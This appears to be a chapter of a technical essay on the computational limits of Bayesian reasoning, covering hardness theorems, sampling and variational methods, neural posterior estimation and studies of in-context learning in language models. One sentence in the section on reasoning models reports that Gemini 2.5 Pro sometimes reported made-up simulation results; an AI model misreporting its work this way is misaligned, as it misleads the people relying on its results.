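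### Choosing an action instead of a number

These results concern probabilities, but a reasoner often needs only a good decision. A doctor who would prescribe the same drug whether the probability is 70% or 90% doesn't need to know which it is. Liu therefore asks when a fast procedure can choose the right action, even if it doesn't compute the posterior.

In Liu's set-up there is a fixed, finite list of hypotheses, called states, and a fixed list of actions. The prior and the payoff of each action in each state are also fixed. The reasoner receives a full description of a simulator and one signal that it produced, and must choose an action. The decision itself can be as simple as anyone likes, because the difficulty lies in reading the signal. Suppose there are two states and these payoffs:

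| Action | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 1 |

A perfect Bayesian chooses A if the posterior probability of state 1 is above 50%, and B if it is below.

Liu's first theorem is that, if P and PP differ, a fast procedure can always choose the best action only when one action is best in every state, so that the signal can be ignored. In every other decision problem, including this one, every fast procedure fails to choose the best action for some simulators.

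The proof turns majority satisfiability into a choice between A and B. Take any formula and build a simulator that picks a random setting of its variables. If the setting fails to satisfy the formula, the simulator produces a certain signal at rates that would make state 1 49% probable. If the setting satisfies the formula, it uses slightly different rates, which would make state 1 51% probable. The reasoner sees the signal but not the setting. If a fraction z of all settings satisfy the formula, the posterior probability of state 1 is

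0.49 × (1 − z) + 0.51 × z = 0.49 + 0.02z.

This is above 50% exactly when z is above one half. A procedure that always chose correctly between A and B would therefore solve majority satisfiability. A small adjustment to the simulator rules out exact ties. The simulator needs only two possible signals, so the difficulty doesn't come from having many signals.

On its own, this theorem is weak evidence that computation limits useful intelligence. If the number of settings that satisfy a 100-variable formula is one more than half the total, the posterior is above 50% by about 10⁻³². A reasoner who chooses B by mistake loses a similarly tiny payoff.

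### A guarantee after every signal

Liu's second theorem allows for mistakes of that size. After every possible signal, the reasoner only has to earn at least a fraction c of what the best action would earn on average given that signal.

Without reading the signal at all, the reasoner can already guarantee something. For each action, divide its payoff in each state by the best payoff available in that state, and take the smallest result. The action with the largest such figure gives the threshold:

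γ = max over actions a of min over states θ of u(a, θ) / M(θ),

where u(a, θ) is the payoff of action a in state θ and M(θ) is the highest payoff in that state. In the example, A earns all of the best payoff in state 1 and 20% of it in state 2, and B the reverse, so γ = 0.2. The theorem is that if P and NP differ, no fast procedure without random choices can guarantee any fraction above γ. Always choosing A guarantees 20%, and 21% is intractable.

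Adding a safe action that yields 0.6 in both states raises the threshold to 0.6, because that is the action's smallest ratio. A perfect Bayesian gains nothing from the new action, because the better of A and B always has an expected payoff of at least 0.6. But the action triples the guarantee for a reasoner who can't read the signal. Choosing between A and B by coin toss has the same effect, since it yields 0.6 on average in either state. Liu shows that random choice can raise the threshold in this way, but that doing better than the best such gamble is again intractable under a closely related assumption.

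The proof eliminates possibilities one at a time, like the earlier argument about estimates within 0.49. It splits a formula into two smaller ones by setting the first variable to true or to false. It then builds a simulator that can produce a special signal in state 1 only if the first smaller formula has a solution, and in state 2 only if the second has one. The procedure is given that signal. If only the second formula had a solution, the signal would prove that the state was 2, and choosing A would earn only 20%. So if the procedure chooses A, the proof can safely discard the second formula, and if it chooses B, the first. Repeating this for every variable leaves one setting of the variables to check.

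### Good performance on average

Requiring success after every signal, however rare, may seem unreasonable, so Liu next asks only for a high payoff averaged over all signals, compared with the average that a perfect Bayesian would earn from the same simulator. This requirement also has a threshold, which is the average payoff of the best fixed action divided by the average payoff of someone who always knows the state. If the two states are equally likely, A earns 0.6 on average and perfect knowledge earns 1, so the threshold is 0.6, with or without the safe action. If state 1 has a prior of 90%, always choosing A earns 0.92 on average, and the threshold rises to that value.

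If BPP and SZK differ, no fast procedure can guarantee more than that for every simulator. Suppose a fast procedure could guarantee 70% of a perfect Bayesian's payoff in the example with equally likely states. Take two simulators whose outputs are either nearly identical or almost completely different, and let the signal come from one simulator in state 1 and from the other in state 2. If the outputs differ, the signal almost always reveals the state, so a perfect Bayesian earns nearly 1 and the procedure must earn nearly 0.7. If the outputs are nearly identical, nobody can earn much more than 0.6. Averaging the procedure's payoffs over simulated signals would therefore show which case holds, which would solve the hardest problems in SZK.

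This result is much more damaging than the theorem about exact choice. When the outputs differ, the signal contains practically all the information the decision requires, and large payoffs depend on it, yet no fast procedure can reliably extract it. Allowing random choices and a fixed chance of failure does not change the threshold.

The proof does need an enormous number of possible signals. If the number is limited, Liu shows that a simple procedure works. Run the simulator N times in each state, count how often each signal appears, and treat those frequencies as the likelihoods. With K possible signals, a target fraction c of the perfect Bayesian's average payoff and a failure probability δ, it is enough to take

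N ≥ [2U²C / ((1 − c)²V²)] × (K ln|A| + ln(2/δ)),

where U is the highest payoff, C is the sum of the squared priors, V is the average payoff of the best fixed action, and |A| is the number of actions. For the example with actions A and B, a target of 90% and a 1% chance of failure, the formula gives:

| Possible signals | Runs needed in each state |
|---|---|
| 10 | about 3,400 |
| 1,000 | about 194,000 |
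| 2⁶⁰ | about 2 × 10²⁰ |

For large K, doubling the number of signals roughly doubles the work, and halving the shortfall from 10% to 5% quadruples it. Liu proves that, at least for one two-state problem and targets of about 97% or more, any method that learns only from a fixed batch of simulated runs needs at least this many runs, up to a constant factor. In that case, saving much computation requires knowing something about the simulator beyond its output.

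The sampling result is compatible with the two theorems that needed only two signals, because the mistakes in those theorems can matter little on average. In the majority example, the signal is common but the two actions are almost equally good. In the elimination argument, the signal may be extremely rare. If a formula with 100 variables has a single solution, its signal appears about once in 10³⁰ runs, so a reasoner who always misreads it loses almost nothing on average. Liu's guarantee must hold after every signal, so such a failure matters as much as any other.

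### How much the theorems rule out

All of Liu's negative results depend on unproved separations between complexity classes. The result about exact choice needs the weakest assumption, that P and PP differ, which must be true if P and NP differ. The result about average performance needs the strongest. Liu points out that several encryption systems already rely on that assumption, so disproving it would undermine them as well as the theorem.

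A larger limitation is that the results describe worst-case hardness. Every fast procedure fails on some simulator, but the theorems don't show how often such simulators occur. Liu acknowledges this and suggests studying how common they are among realistic sources of information. The definition of "fast" is also loose. It includes procedures whose running time grows as the twentieth power of the input size, which would be useless, and excludes procedures whose running time doubles with every added variable, which can be practical for 20 variables.

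MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, considers a reasoner that gives probabilities to mathematical statements, such as a claim about a distant digit of π, without time to prove them. If the reasoner is judged by its score on the worst statement, its best policy is to answer one half to everything, unless it can solve the whole problem exactly. By this worst-case standard, a mathematician with excellent hunches would score no better than someone with none. MacFie prefers to average the score over the statements that come up in practice, so that good hunches improve it.

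The dispute between raw computation and approximation quality also depends on averages over realistic problems. In the worst case neither helps enough, because faster computation lets a reasoner handle only a few more variables, and no fast approximation does better than ignoring the evidence. A method can be good only for some range of problems, so its quality depends partly on whether it suits the problems the reasoner meets.

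### Does the world supply easier problems?

Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij (2011) argued in *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure* that approximation alone can't make an intractable calculation tractable. They were writing for psychologists, many of whom model perception, language and reasoning as Bayesian inference. When critics objected that brains couldn't perform such calculations, a common answer was that brains approximate them. The letter's example is the search for the most probable explanation, meaning the combination of hypotheses with the highest posterior. Finding that combination is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose probability is close to the best, or even one whose probability is above some fixed level, such as 1%.

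Many researchers have nonetheless written fast approximate algorithms that give good answers. Kwisthout and colleagues argue that these algorithms do well only on inputs for which the problem is tractable anyway. In their view, a psychologist who proposes a Bayesian model should identify those inputs and give reasons to think that people's problems are among them.

The best-known subset consists of networks with low treewidth, a measure of how tangled the connections are. In a network with treewidth w, an algorithm can handle at most w + 1 variables at a time, so n yes-or-no variables take roughly n × 2^(w+1) steps. With 1,000 variables, that is about 64,000 steps at a treewidth of 5 and about 2 × 10¹⁸ at a treewidth of 50. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter discovered the importance of treewidth in 1988, according to *Parameterized Completeness Results for Bayesian Inference* (2022). Kwisthout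 and Bodlaender later proved in *Conditional Lower Bounds on the Complexity of Probabilistic Inference* (2009) that algorithms of this kind are in some sense the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. This standard but unproved conjecture is that the time needed to solve satisfiability grows exponentially with the number of variables in the worst case.

The usual reply to worst-case results is that real problems tend to have such structure. *When Are Results from Computational Complexity Not Too Coarse?*, a forum post, gives the example of problems where the computation required grows exponentially only with treewidth, so a large problem can be easy if its treewidth stays small. This reply is reasonable, but it is consistent with the letter's main point that tractability depends on the structure of the inputs.

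A simple network structure doesn't always make these computations easy. Shimony (1994) found in *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* that finding the best explanation stays NP-hard under various restrictions on the network's shape. Kwisthout and de Campos state in their tutorial, *Computational Complexity of Bayesian Networks*, that deciding whether a probability exceeds a threshold is PP-hard even in networks with just two layers, where every node is either a fair coin or true whenever at least one of its causes is true. The model of 600 diseases also has two layers, yet Jaakkola and Jordan quickly got useful rankings from it, which gives some support to the view that typical cases are easier than the worst ones.

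Accepting an approximation does sometimes make the computation easy. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian Inference*, observed that the hardness proofs need conditional probabilities very close to zero. The proofs build logical formulas out of near-certain causes and effects, and ordinary noise makes that impossible. If a symptom's probability ranges from 10% to 40% depending on its causes, the ratio between the extremes is only 4. When every such ratio in a network is moderate, Huggins reports, Dagum and Luby's randomised algorithm quickly gives an estimate within a chosen percentage of the right answer. It doesn't require low treewidth, so it covers tangled networks that would defeat the exact method.

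Approximation can also be easier when the posterior strongly favors one explanation. *Tree-Width and the Computational Complexity of MAP Approximations in Bayesian Networks* considers four ways to approximate the best explanation and finds all of them intractable in general. But for the one that measures success by its expected value, a fast method sometimes exists when the best explanation is highly probable, even in tangled networks. A doctor may therefore find it much easier to diagnose a patient with one obvious disease than a patient with ten equally plausible combinations of diseases.

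How often hard cases occur also depends on who produces the data. A company can choose how to present its accounts, whereas nobody arranges a patient's symptoms to confuse a doctor. Liu suggests that a sender might deliberately make important information require a lot of computation to extract, though the theorems don't establish whether someone could do this just by describing the same process differently. Encryption shows that people can produce hard cases on purpose. An eavesdropper may know the encryption method fully and hold a message that only one key would turn into sensible text. If the key has 128 bits, a machine that tries a billion keys a second would need about 10²² years to test them all, while the intended reader, who has the key, can read the message at once.

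## Which approximation errors shrink with more computation, and which do not?

Faster hardware helps with errors that shrink as a method runs, but not with systematic error. Extra computation helps some of the standard methods for approximating a posterior far more than others.

### Counting random samples

Simple Monte Carlo estimates a probability by drawing samples at random and counting. In the clinic example, about 15% of patients with a fever had the infection. If a doctor could draw imaginary patients from that posterior, the infected fraction of n draws would typically miss the true figure p by

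√(p(1 − p) / n).

The error is about 3.6 percentage points with 100 samples and 0.36 with 10,000. It falls as one over the square root of the number of samples, so each further decimal place of accuracy takes 100 times as many samples, and a millionfold speed-up makes the error 1,000 times smaller.

The formula has no term for the number of possible causes, so ten thousand draws are as precise with 600 diseases as with one. Sampling therefore avoids the sum that doubles with each added disease, but it requires drawing from the posterior, which can be as hard as the original problem. Simulating patients from the prior is easy, but few of them will resemble the patient being diagnosed.

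### Guessing and reweighting

In importance sampling, the reasoner draws hypotheses from a distribution G that is easy to simulate, and weights each one by its target probability divided by its probability under G. It needs to know the weights only up to a constant factor, because it can divide by their total. If the doctor draws imaginary patients from the prior, in which 1% have the infection, each infected patient counts about 15 times and each uninfected one about 0.85 times. The weighted average approaches the correct answer as the number of draws grows, but with 50 draws there is a 60% chance that none of the patients is infected, which makes the estimate zero.

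The number of samples depends on how far the guess is from the target P. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures this distance:

D = Σ P(h) × ln(P(h) / G(h)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the target distribution and the guess is zero if the two are identical, and large if the guess gives little probability to hypotheses that the target favors. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) proved in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that about exp(D) samples are necessary and sufficient under a condition that often holds in large problems. With far fewer, the samples will probably all miss the region that holds most of the target's probability.

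| D | Samples needed, roughly | Time at a million samples a second |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 150 | 0.00015 seconds |
| 10 | 22,000 | 0.02 seconds |
| 20 | 5 × 10⁸ | 8 minutes |
| 50 | 5 × 10²¹ | 160 million years |

A millionfold speed-up adds only about 14 to the largest D that a reasoner can handle, and D grows with the size of the problem. Suppose 100 independent yes-or-no facts are each true with probability 75%, and a guess gives each a probability of 50%. Each fact adds 0.13 to D, so D is 13 and the reasoner needs about 480,000 samples. With 200 facts, it needs about 2 × 10¹¹. The theorem gives these numbers only roughly, with a margin that depends on how much the logarithms of the weights vary. For 100 facts, the margin is a factor of about a hundred in either direction. The older rule, which uses the variance of the estimate, would require five billion samples for 100 facts.

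Sanz-Alonso (2016) later refined the result in *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* by deriving minimum sample sizes from several other measures of distance. *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (2026) refines it further, proposing a simple condition to close the gap between the upper and lower bounds for rare events.

If the reasoner guesses from its prior, D is the amount of information the data supply about the hypotheses. Each bit of this information doubles the number of samples needed, so guessing from the prior is slowest when there is most to learn. In universal search, by contrast, each bit already known from past experience halved the work.

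A better guess can greatly reduce the computation needed. The chance of at least 90 heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin is about 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁷, so a direct simulation would produce such a result once in about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ attempts. If the simulated coin instead lands heads 90% of the time and the program reweights the results, exp(D) is only about 5, and about 500 samples give an estimate within about 10% of the true value. The example comes from Chatterjee and Diaconis, but their figures, roughly 10⁴⁵ and 10²⁸ samples, match neither the binomial formula nor their theorem and appear to be a mistake.

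The paper also considers random paths across a square grid that move only up or to the right. Choosing each step by coin toss until the path hits an edge approximates these paths so well that the required number of samples grows only as the square root of the grid's width. For a grid 10,000 steps wide, exp(D) is about 44, although the number of possible paths has more than 6,000 digits.

Importance sampling can also fail without warning, because samples that have all missed the important region may agree closely. The variation among samples is a natural test of a reasoner's progress, but Chatterjee and Diaconis call it inherently unreliable. An estimate can also be accurate when the samples vary widely. The computer scientist Donald Knuth used a similar method to estimate that a 10 by 10 grid has about 1.6 × 10²⁴ paths that never cross themselves. His running totals fluctuated wildly, but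 an exact count later showed that the estimate was surprisingly accurate.

### Chains that get stuck

Markov chain Monte Carlo starts from one hypothesis and repeatedly proposes a small change, so it doesn't require a good guess at the whole posterior. If the prior times the likelihood is higher for the new hypothesis, the chain moves to it. Otherwise, the chain moves with a probability equal to the new product divided by the old one. The unknown P(d) cancels out of that ratio. Under mild conditions, the share of time the chain spends on each hypothesis approaches its posterior probability as the chain runs longer.

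How long this takes depends on the shape of the posterior. Suppose that disease X and disease Y each explain a patient's symptoms equally well, while having both or neither is a billion times less probable than having X alone. The correct probability is about 50% for each disease. A chain that changes one disease at a time can get from X to Y only through one of the improbable combinations, which takes about two billion steps on average. After a million steps, a chain that started at X will almost certainly still be there, and the estimate from its samples will be 100% for X.

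This error isn't systematic, because it disappears with enough steps, but a reasoner with only a million steps can't distinguish it from one that is. A millionfold speed-up would solve the problem. So would a proposal that swaps the two diseases in one step, because the chain would then get from X to Y almost at once. Starting many chains in different places would reveal both explanations, but the number of chains that end at each would reflect where they started, not how probable each explanation is.

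In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose an AI system that would explain data without pursuing goals. They rejected Markov chains for its calculations as potentially "very slow and inaccurate", largely because the chains have difficulty moving between separate regions of high probability.

### A restricted family of answers

Variational methods replace sampling with optimisation. The reasoner chooses a family of simple distributions and looks for the member q closest to the posterior, as Jaakkola and Jordan did when they tuned their bounds for the 600-disease model. Since the reasoner doesn't know the posterior, it can't measure the distance directly and has to use an indirect method.

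Bayes' rule says that P(d) = P(h, d) / P(h | d) for every hypothesis h, where P(h, d) is prior times likelihood. Taking logarithms, adding and subtracting ln q(h), and averaging over q gives

ln P(d) = Σ q(h) ln[P(h, d) / q(h)] + Σ q(h) ln[q(h) / P(h | d)].

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of q from the posterior, which is never negative. The first sum can therefore never exceed ln P(d), and its name is the evidence lower bound. A program can calculate or estimate it from the prior and the likelihood alone. Since the left-hand side is fixed, every increase in the bound reduces the divergence by the same amount. The program adjusts q until no further change raises the bound, and the error that remains is at least

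min over q in the family of D(q ‖ posterior).

When a program approximates a posterior using a fixed family of distributions, the error of the family's best member is zero only if the family contains the posterior. Otherwise, extra steps bring the program closer to the best member but leave that member's systematic error unchanged.

A common family of distributions treats all the diseases as independent, so no distribution in it can express "X or Y, but not both". In the example, the closest one puts nearly all its probability on one disease, say X, which leaves a divergence of ln 2, or about 0.69. Running the program longer would not reduce this divergence. A mixture of two such distributions, one for each disease, would match the posterior almost exactly, but each step would take somewhat more computation. Extra computation therefore helps here only if it goes toward a richer family.

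The order of the two distributions in the divergence explains the overconfidence. D(q ‖ posterior) is large if q includes something the posterior rules out, but may be small if q omits something the posterior allows. Importance sampling depends on the reverse divergence, D(posterior ‖ q), so a variational answer that omits Y would also be a very poor guessing distribution.

Methods whose error does not shrink with more computation are useful mostly because they are fast. When the true probability is 50%, an estimate from n independent samples has a standard error of 50/√n percentage points, so a fast method with a lasting error of two points is more accurate until the sampler has drawn about 625 samples. Horvitz's curves for the intensive care patient crossed for the same reason.

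Ordinary neural network training is an extreme case of approximation. In the lecture slides *How do we build a general intelligence?*, Wilson (2024) points out that it amounts to approximating the posterior over the network's settings by a single point. A Bayesian would average the predictions of all the settings, weighted by their posterior probabilities. Test error can rise and then fall again as networks get wider. Wilson presents results in which averaging over many settings reduced this rise on an image dataset with 20% of its labels corrupted.

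### Doing the work in advance

All these methods start again with each new question. Amortised inference instead trains a network beforehand to turn data directly into an approximate posterior. If training takes ten hours, the trained network answers each question in a tenth of a second, and a separate calculation would take a minute, the network saves time overall after about 600 questions.

The network's error has two parts: the systematic error of the family of distributions it can output, and the amortisation gap, which is the difference between the best member of that family for a given question and the one the network outputs. A single network has to answer every question, so it may do worse on a particular one than a program that optimises for that question alone. More training and a larger network tend to narrow the gap, and the reasoner can also refine an answer after receiving the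 question.

Bengio and colleagues are optimistic about how far more computation can reduce approximation error. Their network would learn from data generated by a model of the world, so the amount of training would depend on available computation rather than the supply of real data. The training objective has a single best solution, the correct set of probabilities, and they argue that more computation brings the network closer to it. Their example is Go, whose rules fit on a page. A program can generate as many practice games as it has time for, even though perfect play is computationally infeasible.

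But the guarantee holds only in the limit, and they acknowledge that a network can miss an entire region of good hypotheses if training never reaches it. They also note that researchers have so far tested their preferred training methods only on short theories in particular domains. And if the model of the world is wrong, more training brings the network closer to the wrong posterior.

### When cheap theories win

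A limit on computation can also change which theory a reasoner believes. Bengio and colleagues argue that approximate inference favors theories that take little computation to approximate. To judge a theory, the reasoner must estimate how likely the data would be if the theory were true. If only a few of the vast number of possibilities under a detailed theory would produce the data, a reasoner with little computation may miss them and underestimate that likelihood.

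If two theories have equal priors, and their true likelihoods are 0.01 for a detailed theory and 0.001 for a crude one, the exact posterior favors the detailed theory by ten to one. A reasoner that finds only a hundredth of the detailed theory's likelihood but calculates the crude theory's exactly will favor the crude theory by ten to one. The theorem about importance sampling gives reason to expect errors in this direction, because a sampler with far fewer than exp(D) samples usually underestimates the total.

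Bengio and colleagues give physics as a real example. Quantum mechanics applies to molecules, but using it to predict how large ones behave takes too much computation. Chemistry adds approximations that are less general and less accurate but feasible to calculate with, and biology does the same for systems too large for chemistry. A reasoner with limited computation would therefore develop a bias towards trusting chemistry over quantum mechanics for large molecules. Bengio and colleagues see this bias as useful, provided the reasoner keeps each theory to the range in which it works. They argue for this view but report no experiment. The bias would do harm if a reasoner took the crude theory's better score as evidence that the detailed theory was false. More computation would gradually correct that mistake, but more data might make it worse, because a larger dataset is often harder to calculate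 with.

### Networks that learn from simulations

Researchers have a simple recipe for training a network to perform Bayesian inference:

1. Draw a hypothesis from the prior.
2. Simulate data from that hypothesis.
3. Show the network the data, and score it by the logarithm of the probability it gives to the right answer.
4. Repeat with a new hypothesis, adjusting the network to improve its average score.

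Neural posterior estimation trains a network to predict the hypothesis, while a prior-fitted network is trained to predict a new observation from the same source. TabPFN, for example, is a prior-fitted network that reads a table of labelled rows and predicts the label of another row without further training.

In the clinic example, about 900 of 100,000 simulated patients have both the infection and a fever, and 4,950 have a fever without the infection. A network that sees only the fever gets its best average score by answering with the posterior probability of infection, which is 900/5,850, or about 15%. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (Agarwal, Dalal and Misra, 2025) proves more generally that the best possible score for predicting new observations comes from the posterior predictive, the average of all the hypotheses' predictions weighted by their posteriors. Training doesn't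 require calculating a likelihood, so the regulator with a perfect simulator of a drug trial could use this method. But the worst-case results still apply, and for some simulators no network of practical size would get close to the best score.

Agarwal and colleagues measured how closely small networks match the exact posterior on problems where it is known. In one task, each sequence had its own code pairing 20 symbols with 20 others, and a transformer (the type of network language models use) with 2.7 million parameters had to predict each new pairing from those it had already seen. After seven pairings, the right answer is an equal probability for each of the 13 unused symbols. There are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ such codes and the network trained on only 100,000, so it couldn't have memorised them. On new pairings, its predictions diverged from the exact answer by 0.0008. On another task, tracking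 a hidden state that changes at random, the divergence was 0.0001. The paper also reports an average difference in probability of 0.018 for that second task, which is too large to be mathematically consistent with that divergence. The error is small on either figure, but its exact size is uncertain.

Accuracy depended heavily on the type of network. In a test of recalling which of 16 cues went with which target, a transformer reached 100% accuracy, while an LSTM, an older design, got 0.5%, about what guessing would give. The two networks had a similar number of parameters and the same training data. The proof identifies the best possible predictions but doesn't guarantee that a given network can learn them.

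These tests used problems whose exact answers are easy to compute, because checking the network requires those answers. The tests are good evidence that training on simulations can produce accurate posteriors, but weak evidence about problems where the exact posterior is too hard to compute.

### Do language models do this by themselves?

A language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its internal settings. Researchers call this in-context learning. The model's training resembles the recipe above, except that it uses people's writing instead of a simulator. Many researchers have therefore proposed that in-context learning is approximate Bayesian inference. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) builds on this idea, treating a model's output as the result of inferring which hidden concept is behind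 the prompt.

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) gave small open models 50 differently worded prompts about a coin and measured the probability they assigned to heads. All the models began with a bias towards heads. Models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions mostly didn't adjust when told that the coin was unfair, and kept giving heads a probability of about 60% to 80%. Including actual flips in the prompt worked better. Three flips improved the estimates significantly, though even 100 didn't remove the error completely.

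Gupta and colleagues then switched the coin's bias from 75% to 25% halfway through 100 flips. They compared the models with a Bayesian who multiplies the weight of all earlier flips by a factor γ at each new flip. An ordinary Bayesian who assumes a fixed coin has γ = 1. The best-fitting values for the models ranged from 0.31 to 0.91. Gupta and colleagues describe this as Bayesian updating with a slight discount and attribute most of the remaining error to bad priors. The discount seems more than slight, because the total weight of all the flips can't exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is about 11 flips for the model with the highest γ and 1.4 for the one with the lowest. Some discounting makes sense when a coin changes, but if a model always discounts at this rate, more flips will never eliminate its error. In a family of models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, the larger ones were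 no better at learning from the flips, and the largest was often worse.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a property that every Bayesian must have when the order of the data doesn't matter. Suppose that a model reads 50 flips and then invents further flips one by one. The invented flips contain no new information, so on average they shouldn't change its predictions:

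P(next flip is heads | 50 real flips) = P(k-th flip from now is heads | 50 real flips), for every k.

When the models generated 25 coin flips, most models stayed within the range expected from Bayesian inference. GPT-4 was the main exception. Violations were more frequent when they generated 100. With numbers from a bell curve instead of flips, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also failed on made-up records of patients' symptoms and diseases. In two of the models, uncertainty fell more slowly with extra data than it should.

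Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. Their result is strong evidence against exact inference but much weaker evidence against approximate inference, because small errors accumulate as a model generates from its own earlier output. They point out that a 1% chance of error at each step becomes a 63% chance of at least one error over 100 steps. The two sets of coin experiments are fairly consistent with each other if the models use recent evidence in a roughly Bayesian way but have poor priors and drift over long stretches.

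Both of those studies used models that answered immediately. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) also tested newer models that can write out their reasoning first. In the main task, a model was given the prior and all the relevant probabilities, and had to choose experiments to identify a fictional protein from eight candidates. When the models answered immediately, they gave the right protein at least 30 percentage points less probability, on average, than an exact Bayesian that chose its own experiments. The newer models often picked the most probable protein but gave it the wrong probability. When they could reason first, their divergence from the exact posterior fell nearly to zero, and the best of them identified proteins as well as the exact Bayesian did.

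Reasoning alone failed when the likelihoods had no exact formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly identified the need for a Monte Carlo simulation but could not run one, and it sometimes reported made-up simulation results. Once Filbry and colleagues let it run code, it wrote a working simulation and matched their reference answers, which also came from simulation. Extra computation was of little use to the model until it could run a method whose error shrinks with more samples. Only one model took this last test, and it had the full list of proteins and all the probabilities from the start, so it never had to come up with a good prior.

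## How far can a good prior replace missing data?

In the protein task, Filbry and colleagues gave the language models a correct prior along with the question. A reasoner usually has to supply its own prior, often with too little data to correct a bad one. A good prior can make up for hundreds or thousands of missing observations, but the reasoner needs a source for the knowledge in it.

### What calculation cannot extract

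Suppose someone with three siblings says only that the first is male and the second is female. *Inference Speed is Not Unbounded* points out that no mind, however intelligent, could work out the sex of the third, because the statement doesn't contain that information.

The general rule is the data-processing inequality. Let X be an unknown fact, Y the data, and Z anything a reasoner calculates from Y alone. Then

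I(X : Z) ≤ I(X : Y),

where I(X : Y) is the average number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. The proof adds up what Y and Z together reveal about X in two different orders:

I(X : Y) + I(X : Z | Y) = I(X : Z) + I(X : Y | Z).

The term I(X : Z | Y) is the information Z adds about X for someone who already knows Y. It is zero because Z came from Y. The last term, I(X : Y | Z), can't be negative, so I(X : Z) can't exceed I(X : Y).

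Suppose a patient is equally likely to have an infection or not, and a test gives the wrong result 10% of the time. The result supplies about 0.53 of the one bit needed to settle the question. After a positive result, the probability of infection is 90%, and further computation on that result can't change it. But the inequality doesn't limit what the reasoner knew beforehand, so a prior can help.

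### How many observations a prior is worth

We can measure the harm from a poor prior by scoring a forecaster after each observation. The forecaster loses log₂(1/p) bits, where p is the probability they gave to what happened. If it rains, a forecaster who gave rain a 50% chance loses one bit, and one who gave it a 25% chance loses two.

A Bayesian forecaster averages the predictions of many hypotheses. If the true one has prior w, it contributes one term to that average, so for any data d

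P(d) ≥ w × P(d | true hypothesis).

Taking logarithms shows that the Bayesian's total expected loss exceeds that of someone who knew the truth from the start by at most

log₂(1/w) bits.

*On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation* (Hutter, 2007) reviews this bound and several like it. If the true hypothesis has a prior of one in a million, the forecaster loses at most about 20 extra bits in total, however many observations there are. The bound requires the true hypothesis to be among those considered, because no amount of data can raise the probability of a hypothesis whose prior is zero.

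When the unknown is a continuous quantity, such as a coin's exact bias, no single value has positive prior probability. The extra loss then keeps growing, but very slowly. With a prior that treats all biases alike, a forecaster watching a fair coin loses at most about 4.7 extra bits over 1,000 tosses, and each tenfold increase in tosses adds about 1.7 bits.

The same arithmetic gives how much data a true hypothesis needs to overtake a false one. Suppose a reasoner knows that a coin either is fair or lands heads 68% of the time, and the coin is actually biased. Each toss then provides about 0.1 bits of evidence for the bias on average. If the reasoner gave the biased coin a prior of 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million, it needs 20 bits of evidence to reach even odds. That takes about 200 tosses, though the number typically varies by about 75 either way by chance. With a prior of 2⁻⁵, or one in 32,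 about 50 tosses are enough.

| Prior of the true hypothesis | Observations needed at 1 bit each | At 0.1 bits each | At 0.001 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁻⁵ | 5 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 2⁻²⁰ | 20 | 200 | 20,000 |
| 2⁻⁴⁰ | 40 | 400 | 40,000 |

Processor speed doesn't appear in the calculation. A faster machine updates its probabilities sooner after each toss, but it still needs two hundred tosses.

Prior knowledge also replaces data at a different rate than it replaces computation. In universal search, each extra bit of prior knowledge halved the running time. For this coin, each bit saves ten tosses, however many bits the reasoner already has. Thirty bits would shorten a search by a factor of about a billion but save only 300 tosses. Saving 300 observations may still matter a great deal when each one is a clinical trial.

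### Why no prior is good everywhere

Probabilities add up to one, so a prior can favor only a limited number of hypotheses. At most 32 can each have a prior of 1/32, and raising the probability of one means lowering the probability of others.

A reasoner that spreads its prior probability evenly over every possible sequence of a thousand binary digits can't learn from the digits it sees. Whatever the first 500 digits are, half of the sequences that begin that way continue with 0 and half with 1, so the reasoner always predicts 50%. For the same reason, every prediction method is right half the time when its results are averaged equally over all sequences. Researchers call results of this kind no-free-lunch theorems. They show that a method can do better than chance only by assuming something about which patterns to expect. They don't show that all methods do equally well in the actual world,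 which has patterns that most sequences lack.

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a related result without averaging over sequences. For any predictor that a computer can run, he constructs a sequence that makes every guess wrong, by running the predictor and always writing down the opposite of its next guess. If the predictor guesses whichever digit has been more common so far, and 0 if there is a tie, this produces the simple alternating sequence 1, 0, 1, 0, and so on.

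The program that generates a sequence that defeats a given predictor consists of the predictor plus a few instructions, so the sequence's description length is about the same as the predictor's. Legg concludes that a predictor able to learn every sequence with a description length of up to n bits must be at least about n bits long. If it were much shorter, the sequence that defeats it would be among those it is supposed to learn. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time, memory and data.

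Predictors of roughly that length exist. Legg's example runs all programs of up to n bits and uses one that has matched the data so far to predict what comes next. Nearly all of the predictor's length goes to storing one number, the count of those programs that produce digits forever. No general procedure can calculate that number, so somebody would have to build it in.

The theorem is strong evidence against a short, all-purpose learning program that needs only a fast enough computer. It is weaker evidence about learning in practice, because it applies to predictors that must learn every sequence up to some complexity. A simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For instance, one that always guesses 0 is eventually right about any sequence that ends in endless zeros, no matter how random the beginning was.

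### Even a universal prior involves a choice

Solomonoff's prior, which favors hypotheses with short programs, escapes Legg's theorem only because no computer can calculate it. It works for every sequence that a program can generate. Besides a preference for simplicity, it requires a choice of programming language, because a program's length depends on the language, and the theory doesn't determine which one to use.

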